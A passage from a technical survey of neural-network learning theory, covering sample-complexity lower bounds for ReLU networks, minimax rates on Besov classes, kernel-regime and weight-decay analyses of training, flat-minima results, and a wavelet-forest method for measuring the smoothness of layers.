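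The class is a version of Gribonval and colleagues' approximation space of order α, for functions f on the d-dimensional cube. The ReLU networks may have at most L layers and no weight larger than 1 in size, and for every n, one with at most n nonzero weights must come within n^(−α) of f at every point. The learner knows α and L and sees the exact values of f at N points. It may pick the points at random and compute for as long as it likes. Its error is the L^p distance to f, averaged over its own random choices, for the worst f in the class. The question is how large β can be if this error is to fall like N^(−β). (These errors are not squared, so β must be doubled to compare it with the earlier learning rates.)

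Polynomials with n coefficients approximate functions of Sobolev smoothness s, in the strict sense p = ∞, with uniform error of about n^(−s/d), and n point samples are enough to achieve the same rate (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021, *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*). The same counting would suggest that β equals α for networks, because n samples should be enough to determine n weights.

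### A ceiling on the learning exponent

For networks the counting fails. Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that for uniform error, the case p = ∞, the best possible exponent is

β = (1/d) · α/(α + ⌊L/2⌋).

This is always below 1/d, and it drops to zero if the depth may grow without limit. For p = 2 they proved that β is at most 3/2. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, sharpened this and covered every p from 1 to ∞ with one formula. If L is at least 3, then

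β ≤ 1/p + (1/d) · α/(α + ⌊L/2⌋).

With p = 2 and d = 1,000, β therefore cannot exceed 0.501, however large α is. When α is 10, cutting the approximation error tenfold takes 26% more weights, while cutting the guaranteed learning error by the same factor takes about 99 times as many samples.

The ceiling for p = 2 is nearly attainable. Grohs and Voigtlaender show that some method achieves an exponent of at least β = 1/(2 + 2/α), which is 0.455 for α = 10, though the method may be impractical to compute. This exponent does not depend on d. They conclude that deep learning remains viable when a slow rate that does not worsen with dimension is good enough.

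### A spike between the samples

The upper bound comes from functions that are zero except on a small box. Grohs and colleagues place a box of side N^(−1/d)/2 at random in the cube. The probability that the box contains any of the N sample points is at most 2^(−d), so at least half the time it contains none.

Suppose f is a spike inside a box that contains no sample points. All N samples are then zero for both f and −f, so the method must give the same answer for both. Because f and −f are 2‖f‖ apart, that answer is at least ‖f‖ away from one of them. Choosing the sample points at random does not help, because the spike's position and sign are random too. Measuring derivatives at the sample points does not help either, because they are also zero outside the box.

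A spike needs only a small network. Three ReLU units make a tent-shaped function of one coordinate, as in Yarotsky's construction. If h1, …, hd are such tents, one for each coordinate and each with height 1, then

max(0, h1 + … + hd − (d − 1))

equals 1 at the centre of the box and 0 wherever any of the tents is 0. This takes about 9d weights, no matter how narrow the spike is.

A narrow spike must be steep, however, and the class does not allow weights above 1. The network can still build up a steep slope by adding many copies of the same signal. With n weights and L layers it can reach a slope of about n^K, where K = ⌊L/2⌋. A spike of width 1/M and height λ has a slope of about λM, so it needs roughly (λM)^(1/K) weights. Smaller networks can only output something close to zero, which is accurate enough if λ is at most n^(−α). Both conditions hold when

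λ = M^(−α/(α + K)).

With N samples, M is about N^(1/d). The exponent in the bound is then the sum of (1/d) · α/(α + K), which comes from the spike's height, and 1/p, which comes from its volume because that is proportional to 1/N.

For p = 2 and large d, this argument limits the exponent but gives almost no information about the size of the error. With d = 1,000, the box has volume 2^(−1000)/N, so the L² norm of the spike is at most about 3 × 10^(−151)/√N, which is too small to notice. The result for uniform error matters more in practice because that error depends only on the spike's height.

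### Why a Besov ball has no such ceiling

Spikes also limit learning over a Besov ball, but the smoothness constraint keeps narrow spikes low. From here on, p is again the Besov index, and the error is in L². A spike of width h and height λ has a Besov norm of about λ · h^(d/p − s), so in the unit ball its height is at most about h^(s − d/p). At the typical spacing between N samples, h = N^(−1/d), the tallest such spike has an L² norm of about N^(−s/d + 1/p − 1/2). When p is above 2, the learner does worse on a function with a low spike in every gap between samples, where the error is about N^(−s/d).

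These are the worst cases. DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation*, give matching upper and lower bounds for s > d/p. With exact samples, the best possible error is of order

N^(−s/d + (1/p − 1/2)+).

The exponent grows without limit as s increases. But in the network class, the height of a spike shrinks more slowly than its width, even for very large α. The table compares the two classes for d = 10 and p = 2, with at most three layers in the network class.

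| Approximation exponent | Learning exponent, Besov ball | Learning exponent, network class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (s = 10) | 1 | at most 0.55 |
| 2 (s = 20) | 2 | at most 0.57 |
| 10 (s = 100) | 10 | at most 0.59 |

For p below 2, the learning exponent of a Besov ball is smaller than the approximation exponent s/d by 1/p − 1/2, regardless of s. The digit construction doubles the approximation exponent to 2s/d, but this does not speed up learning from either exact or noisy samples, because the learning exponent is at most s/d.

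Besov balls can still be hard to learn even without a ceiling. With s = 2, p = ∞ and d = 1,000, the exponent is 0.002, far below the 0.455 achievable for the network class with α = 10.

Noise also removes much of the contrast. DeVore and colleagues show that noise with standard deviation σ adds a second error term of order (σ²/N)^(s/(2s + d)), provided this is below 1. Take d = 1, s = 2, p = 2 and a million samples. Ignoring constants, the error from exact samples is about 10^(−12). Noise with σ = 0.001 raises it to about 10^(−5), and even σ = 10^(−12) makes the two terms equal. However smooth the function is, the noise term shrinks more slowly than N^(−1/2) as N grows. The gap in L² therefore matters mainly when samples are almost exact, as in computer simulations.

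### Guarantees at every point

The most explicit bounds concern uniform error. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, consider target functions that are themselves ReLU networks, with d inputs, L layers of width at most 3d and weights of size at most c. To guarantee an error of at most 1/1024 at every point, a learner needs at least

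2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples, even if it chooses each point after seeing the earlier values. For d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7 this is about 10^160.

Much of that number comes from how steep these networks can be. If the squared weights in each layer sum to at most 4, which resembles the effect of strong weight decay, the general formula of Berner and colleagues gives about 7 × 10^15 samples, which is far fewer but still intractable. For L² error, by contrast, the number of samples needs to grow only polynomially with d.

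The bound holds even with unlimited computing time, so it does not depend on any conjecture about which problems are hard to compute. Berner and colleagues contrast it with a result by Chen and co-authors on the running time needed to learn ReLU networks. That result relies on unproved assumptions from cryptography.

They also looked for missed spikes in practice. They generated target networks with random weights and trained other networks to imitate them, in 8,640 training runs with 100 to 100,000 samples and one or three inputs. The largest error at any point was clearly higher than the average error. In one example with 100 samples, the largest error was about seven times the L² error, because the target had spikes between the sample points. Nobody designed these spikes, but the reported errors are for the worst of 40 targets, so they do not show how common such spikes are. Random networks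 also may not resemble the functions people want to learn.

The limits are stricter for neural operators, which take a whole function as input. For example, a neural operator might predict the temperature across a metal plate in an hour from the temperature at every point now. Grohs and colleagues cover two popular designs, deep operator networks and Fourier neural operators. Such a model can summarise its input in d numbers, for any d, and pass them to an ordinary network. The exponent therefore cannot exceed 1/p + 1/d for any d, so it cannot exceed 1/p. For uniform error over an infinite-dimensional set of inputs, where p is infinite, this limit is zero, so no method can guarantee that the error falls as a power of N, however small the power.

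Grohs and colleagues suggest that this limit explains why experiments with neural operators show clear convergence rates in the number of samples but rarely match the theoretical rates in the number of parameters. That is plausible, but imperfect training could have the same effect.

### The gap in trained networks

The gap takes its name from earlier experiments. In *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, Adcock and Dexter (2020) trained fully connected ReLU networks on up to about a thousand exact samples, using the standard training methods of the time. They compared the networks with compressed sensing, which here means fitting a combination of polynomials while favouring combinations with few large coefficients.

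On a very smooth function of eight variables, the networks never got beyond three correct digits, while compressed sensing reached nearly eight. The networks did better than compressed sensing on less smooth functions. On a rougher function of eight variables, compressed sensing had an error of about 0.02, and the best networks had about a fifth of that. On a function that jumps from 0 to 1 across a plane, compressed sensing did not converge in two or four dimensions, and the networks reached at most two correct digits.

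Grohs and Voigtlaender present their theorems as confirming the gap seen in these experiments, but this seems wrong for the smooth function. Compressed sensing recovered that function to eight digits from the same number of samples, so the samples contained enough information and the networks must have failed for another reason, most likely their training. Training also seems to be the problem for the jump function. A network with only five nonzero weights can approximate it arbitrarily closely, but only if some of those weights are very large, and Adcock and Dexter found that their trained networks' weights never grew large enough. A network can therefore fall short of its approximation rate even when the data would allow it to do better.

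Adcock and Dexter also proved that one can close the gap for very smooth (analytic) functions. They fix the hidden layers in advance to compute polynomials and train only the last layer, with a suitable penalty on its weights. The resulting network is as accurate as compressed sensing but no better, and it loses the flexibility that let ordinary networks handle jumps. *Reconstruction of frequency-localized functions from pointwise samples* (2025) contains a similar theorem for functions that a different fixed basis, the Slepian functions, approximates well. In both cases, prior knowledge of the target replaces most of what a network would normally have to learn.

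### Worst cases and real targets

The impossibility theorems show that every method fails on some function in the class, but they do not show that it fails on most of them. Berner and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the poor behaviour is typical. Real targets need not contain hidden spikes, and a learner with good reason to rule out isolated spikes faces a smaller class, to which the bounds may not apply.

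A mild condition is not enough to rule out such spikes. Grohs and colleagues expect the gap to persist if the target must also have bounded slope, and the spike argument supports this. If a spike's width and height are both about 1/M, its slope stays bounded as M grows. It is lower than the spikes in the proof, so it still belongs to the class, and it again gives a ceiling of 1/p + 1/d. A higher ceiling requires narrow spikes to be much lower than they are wide, and a Besov condition with large s ensures this.

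The reply is therefore a good defence of deep learning on particular problems, but the fact that small networks approximate a target well does not by itself imply that a few samples are enough to learn it.

It is also unclear how far the theorems extend beyond the ReLU. The proofs use the fact that scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. A similar result exists for the squared ReLU, but Grohs and colleagues know of none for smooth activation functions such as the GELU, which most Fourier neural operators use.

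## Whether training reaches the rates the theorems promise

The error rates for deep networks on Besov classes apply to the network with the smallest training error. Real networks get their weights from gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. A few theorems cover gradient descent from start to finish. Others describe the solutions that weight decay or a large step size favours, without showing that training reaches them.

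### Wide networks as kernel methods

When a network has very many units in each layer, a tiny change in every weight is enough to fit the data. For changes this small, the output is almost a linear function of the weights, which makes training much easier to analyse. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, use this near-linearity to derive error rates for deep networks trained by gradient descent. Their networks are fully connected, with a smooth, bounded activation function such as tanh in place of the ReLU. The inputs lie on the unit sphere, the output weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts all the other weights.

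Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the output at x with respect to the weights, taken at the start of training. The neural tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

and it settles to a fixed function as the width grows. This limit defines a kernel method that starts from g0 = 0 and updates

g_(k+1)(x) = g_k(x) − (η/n) · Σ (g_k(xi) − yi) · K(xi, x),

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the n examples. Zhou and colleagues prove that after T steps the mean squared difference between the network and the kernel method is at most of order d(ηT)^4/m, where m is the width. (This leaves out logarithms and a factor that grows exponentially with depth.) The largest contribution comes from the gap between the random kernel of a finite network and its limit. The gap is of order √(d/m), and T steps of training magnify it by up to (ηT)².

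The network therefore inherits whatever the theory of kernel methods can prove. Write λi for the eigenvalues of the kernel and ci for the coefficients of the target function in the corresponding eigenfunctions. The theorem assumes that the sum of (ci/λi^β)² is bounded, for some β > 0, and uses a number γ between 0 and 1 to measure how slowly the eigenvalues decay. If 2β + γ > 1, a network that stops training after about n^(1/(2β + γ)) steps has an excess error of order

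n^(−2β/(2β + γ)),

up to logarithms, which is the minimax rate for this class. The width must be at least of order d · n^((2β + 4)/(2β + γ)). With β = 1/2, γ = 1 and a million examples, that is 10^15 · d units per layer. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example per step, has the same rate but needs even wider networks.

A network in this regime loses its advantage over linear estimators on unevenly smooth functions. In the kernel update, the outputs y1, …, yn enter only through a weighted sum whose weights depend on the inputs. Since g0 is zero, g1 is linear in the outputs, and so is every later g_k. Kernel gradient descent with a stopping time fixed in advance is therefore a linear estimator. For functions with narrow spikes (s = p = 1, one input), its worst-case squared error is at least of order n^(−1/2). The spike calculation assumes only noise of fixed variance and also works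 on a circle, so it covers the setting of Zhou and colleagues.

Ignoring constants, the kernel method's squared error on the worst spike is 10^(−3) with a million examples. If the network's predictions differ from the kernel method's by a mean square of 10^(−4), then by the triangle inequality the network's squared error on the same spike is nearly 5 × 10^(−4) or more, compared with 10^(−4) for the best-fitting sparse network. Widening the network only brings its predictions closer to the kernel method's.

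This is consistent with the claim of minimax optimality, because the condition on the coefficients ci describes an ellipsoid, and Pinsker showed that linear methods lose little on ellipsoids. The class is also smaller than the exponents suggest. With tanh or sigmoid activations and inputs spread evenly over the sphere, the kernel is infinitely differentiable and its eigenvalues fall faster than any power of i. For every β above zero, the condition then admits only infinitely differentiable functions, which excludes a function with even a single kink, such as |x1|.

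Depth contributes little in this theorem too. Zhou and colleagues choose starting weights in pairs that cancel, so that the initial output is exactly zero. This also makes the initial gradient zero for every layer except the last hidden one, so to first order only that layer learns. In their experiment with a quadratic target function of five variables, increasing the network width from 64 to 512 brought both the predictions and the test error closer to those of the kernel method. They acknowledge that their analysis covers only networks that stay close to their linear approximation, and leave training with substantial feature learning as an open problem.

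Yang and Li (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials*, try to get beyond this regime. They train a modified network with one hidden layer to learn degree-k polynomials in d variables on the sphere, adding a projection that confines the learned function to a low-dimensional subspace. With n examples, the squared error is of order d^k/n, which is nearly optimal, provided n is at least on the order of d^(2k). For quadratics in 100 variables, that is on the order of 10^8 examples. Yang and Li describe the projection as feature learning. But if the degree is known, the subspace depends only on the inputs, so the trained network should still be close to a linear estimator.

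### Random inner weights

Michael Kohler and his co-authors analyse gradient descent on networks of finite width with logistic activation, for target functions of Hölder smoothness s (which they call p). Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026) review the earlier results in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*. In 2025 Kohler and Krzyżak obtained a rate close to n^(−1/(1 + d)) for s = 1/2, which is nearly minimax. Kohler then proved a rate of n^(−2s/(2s + d) + ε) for every s and every ε > 0. The network outputs a weighted sum of a huge number of small deep subnetworks, which run in parallel and have random inner weights. Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer extend this result to examples that depend on one another, as in a time series, provided the dependence decays exponentially.

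The proofs rely more on random initialisation than on learning. If there are enough random subnetworks, some will lie close to the ones that a good approximation needs. Gradient descent then only has to find suitable output weights, and the relevant inner weights stay close to their starting values. Kohler and colleagues report, as an interesting by-product of this work, that learning the inner weights is not important.

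In August 2026 the same three authors removed the ε. Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, start with a fully connected network and randomly prune it before training, so that each unit beyond the first hidden layer keeps connections to only r units in the layer before. The output weights start at zero. Each gradient step begins with a trial size of 1/n and halves it until the training error falls by enough, and training stops once the step sizes add up to 1. The expected squared error is at most a constant times

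(log n)^(4dL + 3) · n^(−2s/(2s + d)),

where L is the number of layers. This is the first of their results to match the minimax rate up to logarithms.

The theorem requires a network far too large to be practical. It assumes r ≥ 4(s + d)², at least log2(s + d) layers, and a width that grows faster than n to the power 8L · r^(L−1) · (d + 1) + 10. For one input (d = 1) and s = 2, the smallest choices are r = 36 and L = 2, and the width must grow faster than n^1162. The logarithmic factor in this case is (log n)^11, which with a million examples turns a rate of about 10^(−5) into a bound of about 5 × 10^7. The procedure also requires knowing s in advance, because s determines the range of the initial weights.

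Kohler and colleagues also tested a much smaller version, with four layers of 2,000 units each, on 100 to 400 noisy examples of a function of one variable. They used held-out data to choose the stopping time and the range of the input weights. The table gives median squared errors over 50 datasets at the higher of two noise levels.

| Method | 100 examples | 200 examples | 400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
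| Pruned network | 0.0086 | 0.0056 | 0.0035 |
| Ordinary network, 3 hidden layers | 0.0136 | 0.0067 | 0.0037 |
| Ordinary network, 5 hidden layers | 0.0146 | 0.0075 | 0.0039 |
| Smoothing spline | 0.0076 | 0.0053 | 0.0033 |

The pruned network beat the ordinary ones here, though the five-layer network had the lowest error of any method at the lower noise level with 400 examples. The smoothing spline had the lowest error in the other five settings, even though the test function has a jump, which should favour methods that adapt to local roughness.

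The inner weights hardly change during training, so the trained network is essentially a combination of fixed random functions, and its predictions are nearly linear in the training outputs. Linear estimators can reach the minimax rate on Hölder classes, so this limitation does not show there. But neither these theorems nor the kernel results give any reason to expect an advantage over linear estimators on Besov classes with p below 2.

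The August paper contains a second theorem, for inputs near a surface of dimension d*, in which d* replaces d in the exponent. The theorem does little to answer the objection that real data never lie exactly on a surface, because it requires the inputs to lie within n^(−1/(2s + d*)) · (log n)^(−4L − 1) of the surface. With d = 1,000, d* = 30, s = 2 and n = 1,000,000 examples, the theorem needs L = 10 layers, and the permitted distance is about 10^(−47).

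### Weight decay as a sparsity penalty

Weight decay, a common training technique, adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the training error. Zhang and Wang show that in a suitable architecture it selects a few learned basis functions, much as wavelet thresholding selects wavelets. Their network adds the outputs of M parallel subnetworks, each with L layers and a fixed width.

Because a ReLU's output scales with its input, one can multiply the weights in one layer by a positive number c and divide those in the next by c without changing the subnetwork's output, as long as the offsets change to match. Let N1, …, NL be the sizes of a subnetwork's L weight matrices (the square roots of their sums of squared weights), and let a be the product of these sizes. Rescaling changes the individual sizes but not a. The penalty N1² + … + NL² is smallest when all the sizes are equal, and its value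 is then L · a^(2/L). At the minimum, the total penalty is thus

λL · (a1^(2/L) + … + aM^(2/L)),

where aj is the coefficient of the j-th subnetwork and the subnetwork itself, scaled to a standard size, acts as a learned basis function.

The exponent 2/L determines how strongly the penalty favours a few large coefficients over many small ones. With two layers the exponent is 1, and the sum of the aj^(2/L) is the same for one subnetwork with coefficient 1 as for a hundred subnetworks with coefficient 0.01 each. With ten layers the exponent is 0.2, and the sum is about 40 times as large for the hundred subnetworks. As depth increases, the sum approaches the number of subnetworks in use.

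If the target function lies in a Besov space with s > 1 + d/p, the minimiser of the penalised training error has a squared error of order

n^(−(2s/d)(1 − 2/L)/(2s/d + 1 − 2/(pL)))

at the training inputs, up to logarithms, plus a constant that doesn't shrink as n grows. As L increases, the exponent approaches the minimax value 2s/(2s + d), because the penalty selects more sharply. The constant falls exponentially with L, because deeper subnetworks can imitate spline bumps more accurately, and a depth of order log n makes it negligible. The table gives the exponent for one input, s = 3 and p = 1.

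| Layers per subnetwork | Exponent of n in the error |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.46 |
| 10 | −0.71 |
| 30 | −0.81 |
| 100 | −0.84 |
| No limit (minimax rate) | −0.857 |
| Best possible for a linear estimator | −0.833 |

Solving for L shows that the guaranteed rate beats the linear one only with more than 62 layers. For p = 1 and s closer to 2, the smallest value the theorem allows, this still takes more than 26 layers. The claim that weight decay lets networks outperform kernel methods is therefore correct in the limit, but the theorem does not establish it at moderate depth.

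The result is more convincing as an answer to the complaint that the architecture must suit an unknown smoothness s. The number of subnetworks, M, can be arbitrarily large because the bound on the estimation error depends on the size of the penalty, not on M. Only λ needs tuning, which can be done on held-out examples. Because the subnetworks learn their own basis functions, the same network can also handle a target function whose smoothness varies between regions.

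The theorem still assumes that training finds the exact minimum. The condition s > 1 + d/p also rules out functions with jumps, because the large weights they require would make the penalty grow without limit.

Zhang and Wang tested the parallel network on two functions of one variable, including a wave whose frequency changes along the interval. Like trend filtering and wavelet denoising, the network followed the rapid changes without adding noise elsewhere. Most of its subnetworks shrank to constants. An ordinary fully connected network with weight decay behaved more like a smoothing spline and did not appear to adapt to local roughness. The equivalence between weight decay and a sparsity penalty therefore seems to depend on the parallel architecture, and it may not explain what weight decay does in standard networks.

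### Variation spaces

For a network with a single hidden layer, the same rescaling argument turns weight decay into a penalty proportional to

Σ |vk| · ‖wk‖,

where wk is the vector of input weights of unit k and vk is its output weight. Parhi and Nowak (2026), in *Compositional Function Spaces for Deep Learning*, use this quantity to define a function space, so that the space contains what weight decay favours by construction. Such spaces are known as variation spaces.

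With one input, |vk| · |wk| is the size of the change in slope at the corner that unit k adds to the graph, so the sum is the total change in slope, ∫|f″(x)| dx. The space of functions for which this integral is finite lies between two Besov spaces with s = 2 and p = 1, one with q = 1 and the other with q = ∞. The variation space therefore adds little to the Besov account in one dimension.

For functions of several inputs, Parhi and Nowak define the norm through the Radon transform, which gives the integral of a function over every hyperplane. A ReLU unit bends along a single hyperplane, so its transform becomes a single spike after suitable filtering and two derivatives. The norm measures the total size of these spikes.

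Functions that are simple in a variation space can be complex in a Besov space, and vice versa. A single unit, max(0, w · x), with 1,000 inputs and ‖w‖ = 1 has a variation norm of 1, and this norm doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Its Besov smoothness for p = 1 is only 2, because of the bend, and the minimax rate over a Besov ball with s = 2 and d = 1,000 is about n^(−0.004). By contrast, a narrow isolated bump is a single term in a spline expansion, but a shallow network has to build it from bends in many directions. Variation spaces therefore seem better for describing shallow networks with many inputs, and Besov spaces for describing functions with local irregularities.

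Parhi and Nowak's earlier work showed that, among all functions in the space that fit N examples exactly, one with the smallest norm is a ReLU network with at most N hidden units, plus a linear function of the inputs. The 2026 article, a revised version of a 2022 paper, extends this to compositions of functions from such spaces. The solutions are deep networks with skip connections and weight matrices of limited rank. Their width is at most of the order of the square of the number of examples, so with a thousand examples each layer could have about a million units. The penalty again corresponds to forms of weight decay. The theorem describes the minimisers but not how to find them, and Parhi and Nowak call their approach "agnostic to any optimization algorithm".

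Their theory is specific to the ReLU. *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) defines related spaces for other activation functions.

### Large steps in one dimension

Even without weight decay, the step size limits where gradient descent can settle. Suppose the training error near a minimum is (λ/2)θ² in some direction, where λ is the curvature. A step of size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ, so if λ exceeds 2/η, each step lands further from the minimum than the last. Gradient descent can therefore settle only at a minimum whose largest curvature is at most 2/η, so larger steps require flatter minima. In practice, the curvature often rises to about 2/η during training and then stays near that value, which is called the edge of stability.

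Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, work out what flatness implies for a network with one input and one hidden layer of any width. If the inputs lie between −X and X, with X at least 1, every solution that is flat enough satisfies

∫ |f″(x)| · g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + X · (root-mean-square training error).

The weight g(x) depends on the inputs and is largest in the middle of the data, falling towards zero at the ends. Apart from g, the left side is the norm that weight decay controls, so a large step size, like weight decay, favours functions with few or gentle corners.

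Flatness prevents the network from fitting noise exactly. If the n inputs are evenly spaced, the true function is zero and the noise has standard deviation σ, then neighbouring outputs differ by about σ over a distance of about 1/n. The slope of any function through all the points therefore changes by about σn at each point, for a total change of order σn². The weight g does not alter this order. Gradient descent can settle at such a function only if the step size η is at most of order 1/n², which is around 10^(−6) for 1,000 examples.

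Schmidt-Hieber conjectured that gradient descent on noisy data ends up close to a curve through all the data points, so that regression needs further regularisation. Qiao and colleagues cite a similar result for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. But larger steps themselves provide regularisation, at least for this simple network.

Qiao and colleagues also prove that flat solutions achieve the minimax squared error rate of n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors, for target functions with bounded ∫|f″|. The bound applies in the interior of the data, where g stays above a fixed constant. For evenly distributed inputs, this region includes the middle two-thirds of the interval.

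They compare this with a rate of n^(−2/3) for kernel methods, which appears to be a mistake. The class corresponds to s = 2 and p = 1, for which Suzuki's formula and Zhang and Wang both give n^(−3/4) as the best linear rate. With a million examples, and ignoring constants, the advantage over kernel methods is then a factor of two instead of six. Even so, this result is the only one here in which plain gradient descent, without weight decay, has a better rate than every linear estimator.

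The theorem assumes that the trained network fits the noisy examples at least as well as the true function does. The authors acknowledge that they cannot prove gradient descent achieves this, but in their simulations it did, for a wide range of step sizes. Larger steps produced functions with fewer corners. As the step size increased, the test error first fell, then rose because very flat solutions cannot follow the target function. The step size thus plays the same role as the smoothing parameter of a spline.

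### Flat minima in higher dimensions

The good rate does not hold in higher dimensions. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, study the same kind of network with inputs distributed evenly over the unit ball in d dimensions. Flatness again bounds a weighted variation norm, in which the contribution of a unit whose bend lies at distance t from the centre is multiplied by a factor of order (1 − t)^(d + 2). In ten dimensions, this factor is about 4 × 10^(−9) times as large at t = 0.8 as at the centre, so a unit at t = 0.8 can have very large weights without making the minimum sharp.

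Such a unit is active only on a thin cap near the surface, which contains few examples. The number of separate caps that fit on a sphere grows exponentially with d, so in high dimensions a network can use one unit for each small group of examples and fit their noise. Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering". Their bounds on the squared error for target functions in the weighted space are given below. The upper bound holds for flat solutions that fit well, and the lower bound holds for every method.

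| Inputs | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1, whole interval | n^(−4/11) | n^(−1/2) |
| 5 | n^(−0.096) | n^(−0.33) |
| 10 | n^(−0.049) | n^(−0.18) |

The first row shows how much the n^(−4/5) rate in one dimension depends on leaving out the ends of the interval. The bounds are far apart, but both exponents tend to zero as d grows. Weight decay favours networks with a small variation norm, and for these networks the difference between training and test error shrinks like n^(−1/4) in any dimension.

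The lower bound concerns worst cases, but Liang and colleagues also tested one of the easiest targets, training networks on noisy values of a linear function. With a large step size and no weight decay, the rate at which the error fell with n slowed to about n^(−0.1) in five dimensions, whereas with weight decay it stayed faster than n^(−0.5).

In ten dimensions, with 512 examples and noise of variance 1, the network trained with large steps had a squared error of about 1.1, roughly what a network would get by fitting all the noise. Each of its units was active on at most about 10% of the examples. A second network, trained with weight decay and a much smaller step size, had an error of about 0.055. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, but smaller steps allow sharper minima, so weight decay is the more likely reason for the improvement.

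### Where the data lie

Real images do not fill a ball evenly, and the effect of flatness depends heavily on where the data are. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, consider a family of distributions on the unit ball in which the proportion of inputs within ε of the surface is about ε^α. For small α most of the inputs are near the surface, where it is easy to cut off a few of them with a hyperplane. For bounded weighted norms, the guaranteed gap between training and test error can shrink no faster than

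n^(−2α/(d − 1 + 2α)).

With five inputs, the exponent is about 0.71 for α = 5 and 0.05 for α = 0.1. In experiments with five inputs, the error also fell faster with n for larger α.

The extreme case is data on the sphere, where a hyperplane can separate any single example from the rest, so a network with one unit per example can fit arbitrary labels. Liang and colleagues prove that for labels between −1 and 1 it can do so with a largest curvature of at most 1 + 3/n. This solution is compatible with any step size up to nearly 2, whereas in one dimension fitting the noise required steps of order 1/n². Flatness alone therefore does not prevent overfitting on the sphere. However, removing the offsets from the hidden units restores a rate of about n^(−1/4) for inputs spread evenly over the sphere.

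Low-dimensional data have the opposite effect. If the inputs lie on a fixed number of m-dimensional balls in a space of any dimension, the gap between training and test error for flat solutions is at most of order n^(−1/(2m + 4)), up to logarithms. On each ball, only the component of a unit's weight vector along the ball affects the output, so the network has far fewer ways to isolate individual examples.

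The experiments fit this prediction well for m = 1. With data on 20 lines, the error fell at almost the same rate in 10 dimensions as in 500. In 50 dimensions, with noise of variance 1, a network trained on the lines had a squared error of 0.07, compared with 1.02 for one trained on the sphere.

The theorem's guarantee is much weaker for images. With m = 30, close to some estimates of the intrinsic dimension of image datasets, the bound is n^(−1/64), which is 0.81 for a million examples, ignoring constants. The theorem also assumes that the data lie on a few flat pieces, which images do not. Liang and colleagues therefore trained a network on 30,000 MNIST images and, for comparison, on 30,000 random Gaussian inputs, with labels from the same function. The network soon fitted the noise in the Gaussian data exactly, but on MNIST it resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps. Its MNIST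 errors were largest for images at the edge of the dataset, which a hyperplane can separate from most of the others. These results support the proposed mechanism, but they come from a network with one hidden layer, and the theory does not yet extend to deeper networks.

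## How the Besov smoothness of a layer is measured

Elisha and Dekel estimate how smoothly the training labels vary across a layer's feature space. Because they use features the network has already learned, their method works for any architecture and needs no theorem about training. They fit a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides the space into boxes and predicts the average label in each box. The smoothness index α is the rate at which the error falls as pieces of the forest are added from largest to smallest.

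### From features to wavelets

The first step is to run every training image through the network and record the layer's output as a vector. In a convolutional layer, Elisha and Dekel take the features after the nonlinearity and pooling. They scale all features to between 0 and 1, so that each layer's vectors lie in a unit cube. They place the class labels at the corners of a simplex, which has nine dimensions when there are ten classes. The position of a group of images' average label in the simplex then gives the share of each class in the group.

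Next they fit a random forest that predicts labels from features. Each tree first cuts the whole cube in two at a threshold on one feature. The feature and threshold are the ones that leave the least label variance within the two parts. The tree then cuts each part the same way, and so on. To make the trees differ, one usually grows each on a random sample of the images and limits each cut to a random subset of the features.

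Every cut produces two wavelets, one for each new region. Inside its region, a wavelet equals the region's average label minus the parent region's average label, and it is zero everywhere else. Suppose the parent region contains 50 cat images with label 0 and 50 dog images with label 1, so its average label is 0.5. A cut puts 45 cats and 15 dogs on one side, and 5 cats and 35 dogs on the other. The new averages are 0.25 and 0.875, so the wavelets have heights −0.25 and +0.375.

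*Wavelet decompositions of Random Forests* (Elisha and Dekel, 2016), which introduced the method, defines the size of a wavelet as its height times the square root of the number of examples in its region. In the example, the squared sizes are 0.0625 × 60 = 3.75 and 0.140625 × 40 = 5.625. Their sum, 9.375, is exactly the amount by which the cut reduces the total squared error (from 25 to 15.625). This equality holds for every cut, so the cut that leaves the least variance also produces the pair of wavelets with the largest total squared size.

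Adding the wavelets on the path from the whole cube to a final box gives the average label in that box, because the intermediate averages cancel. The forest's prediction is therefore the sum of all the wavelets divided by the number of trees.

### Reading off the slope

The M-term approximation uses the M largest wavelets from all the trees combined. They can come from any level, and a small region's wavelet can be included even if its parent's is not. The M-term error is the root-mean-square distance between this approximation and the true labels of the training images. Elisha and Dekel model this error as c · M^(−α), so log error is a straight line in log M, and they find its slope, −α, by least squares.

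If the error falls from 0.40 at M = 10 to 0.21 at M = 100, then

α = log(0.40/0.21) / log(100/10) ≈ 0.28.

At this rate, halving the error takes about 12 times as many wavelets, whereas with α = 1 it would take twice as many. Elisha and Dekel found values of α from 0.02 to 0.99 on twelve tabular datasets, without using a neural network. The approach generalises one that Ronald DeVore and co-authors used in 1992 to compute the smoothness of a single image.

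### Why the slope should measure smoothness

The tree-based definition of smoothness compares the changes in a function f within each region Ω of the tree with the region's volume |Ω|. The function has smoothness α if the sum

( Σ ( |Ω|^(−α) · ω(f, Ω) )^τ )^(1/τ), with 1/τ = α + 1/p,

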